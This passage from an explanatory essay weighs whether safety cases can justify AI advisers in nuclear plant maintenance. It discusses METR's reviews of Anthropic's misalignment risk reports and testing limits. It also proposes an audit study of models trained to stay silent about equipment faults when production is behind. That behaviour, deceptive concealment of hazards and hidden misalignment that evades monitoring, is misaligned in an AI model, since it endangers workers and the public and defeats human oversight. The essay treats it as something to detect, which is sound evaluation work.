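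BLEU also doesn't check facts, as Lee acknowledges. An answer that says "close the valve" instead of "open the valve" can still score well. Part of the improvement may have come from style, since the average answer fell from 71 words to 23 and shorter answers would match short references better. Lee's descriptions of individual neurons, such as one for "procedural logic", rest on reading a few answers and are best treated as hypotheses.

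The main limitation for the safety case is that Lee studied the model's knowledge. Finding the neurons that help a model describe a cooling system would support the first line of the pump table, but it would not show whether the model mentions a fault when a manager wants to keep operating. Lee also studied only one small model and one type of reactor, which can't establish that the method works for larger models or other plants.

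### An outside review of a developer's case

AI companies have begun to write something close to safety cases for their general models, and outside reviews show how persuasive these are. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. It had called the risk "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic supports its conclusion with claims including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely.

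METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

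They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions.

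An earlier review followed the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate to show this. METR was persuaded mainly by other evidence, including its own tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no", which the conclusion alone would not have revealed.

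A plant can't rely on the argument from limited ability that reassured METR, because a model with little ability can still report to a technician that a bad bearing is sound. A less capable model may even be more dangerous in that role.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that others can judge it. A claim that an adviser misses fewer than 1% of bearing faults is easier for a plant to test because it is precise, and a supplier could publish the cases and the grading with confidential details removed.

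### Could such evidence ever be enough?

Many safety engineers think a specialised model cannot be shown to be safe enough for the most dangerous uses. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates even for conventional software, because the tests would take too long. The problem is worse for large models, since engineers cannot check them by reading the design instead. Bye adds that the safety requirements for a nuclear plant should stay the same whatever technology the system uses. On this view, a company that can't produce the evidence should change what it uses the model for rather than lower the standard.

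More optimistic people reply that few uses need the model to meet such a standard alone. If a plant needs a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 and an independent switch fails 1 time in 100, the model's failure rate only needs to be below 1 in 100. Showing that takes 300 tests without a failure instead of 30,000. They also point out that plants let engineers inspect pumps based on qualifications, supervision and a record of past work, without testing them 30,000 times, and that a model could build up a record much faster than a person.

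The calculation with the switch is sound if the two fail independently, which the safety case must prove. The comparison with engineers is weaker, because a model would have a comparable record only if the plant kept the same version for years and gave up improvements.

A good safety case looks achievable, using tests that companies can afford, for a model that only advises and is backed by independent protection. No evidence available today comes close to supporting one for a model that would be the last barrier between a fault and a death. The hard cases are in between, especially hazards such as the cracked shaft, where the plant has no separate protection and relies on an engineer who may have stopped checking.

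Sceptics should reconsider if auditors could reliably find deliberately hidden misalignment. Researchers could train 120 copies of a maintenance model and teach half of them to stay silent about faults when production is behind. Auditors would then examine all the copies without knowing which were which. If they identified all 60 bad copies and wrongly accused few of the good ones, the 3/n rule would put their miss rate for this kind of misalignment below 5%. Anthropic already cites experience with deliberately adversarial training among its reasons for thinking that hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Misalignment that arises by accident might still be harder to find than planted misalignment. Sceptics could therefore also reasonably ask for several years of use in which an unchanged model's failure rate stayed within the limit predicted by its tests.

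Optimists should reconsider if auditors missed many of the bad copies, or if models with clean test records gave dangerous answers much more often in plants than in tests. A company could start checking the second now by grading a random sample of live answers every month and comparing the failure rate with the one in its safety case.
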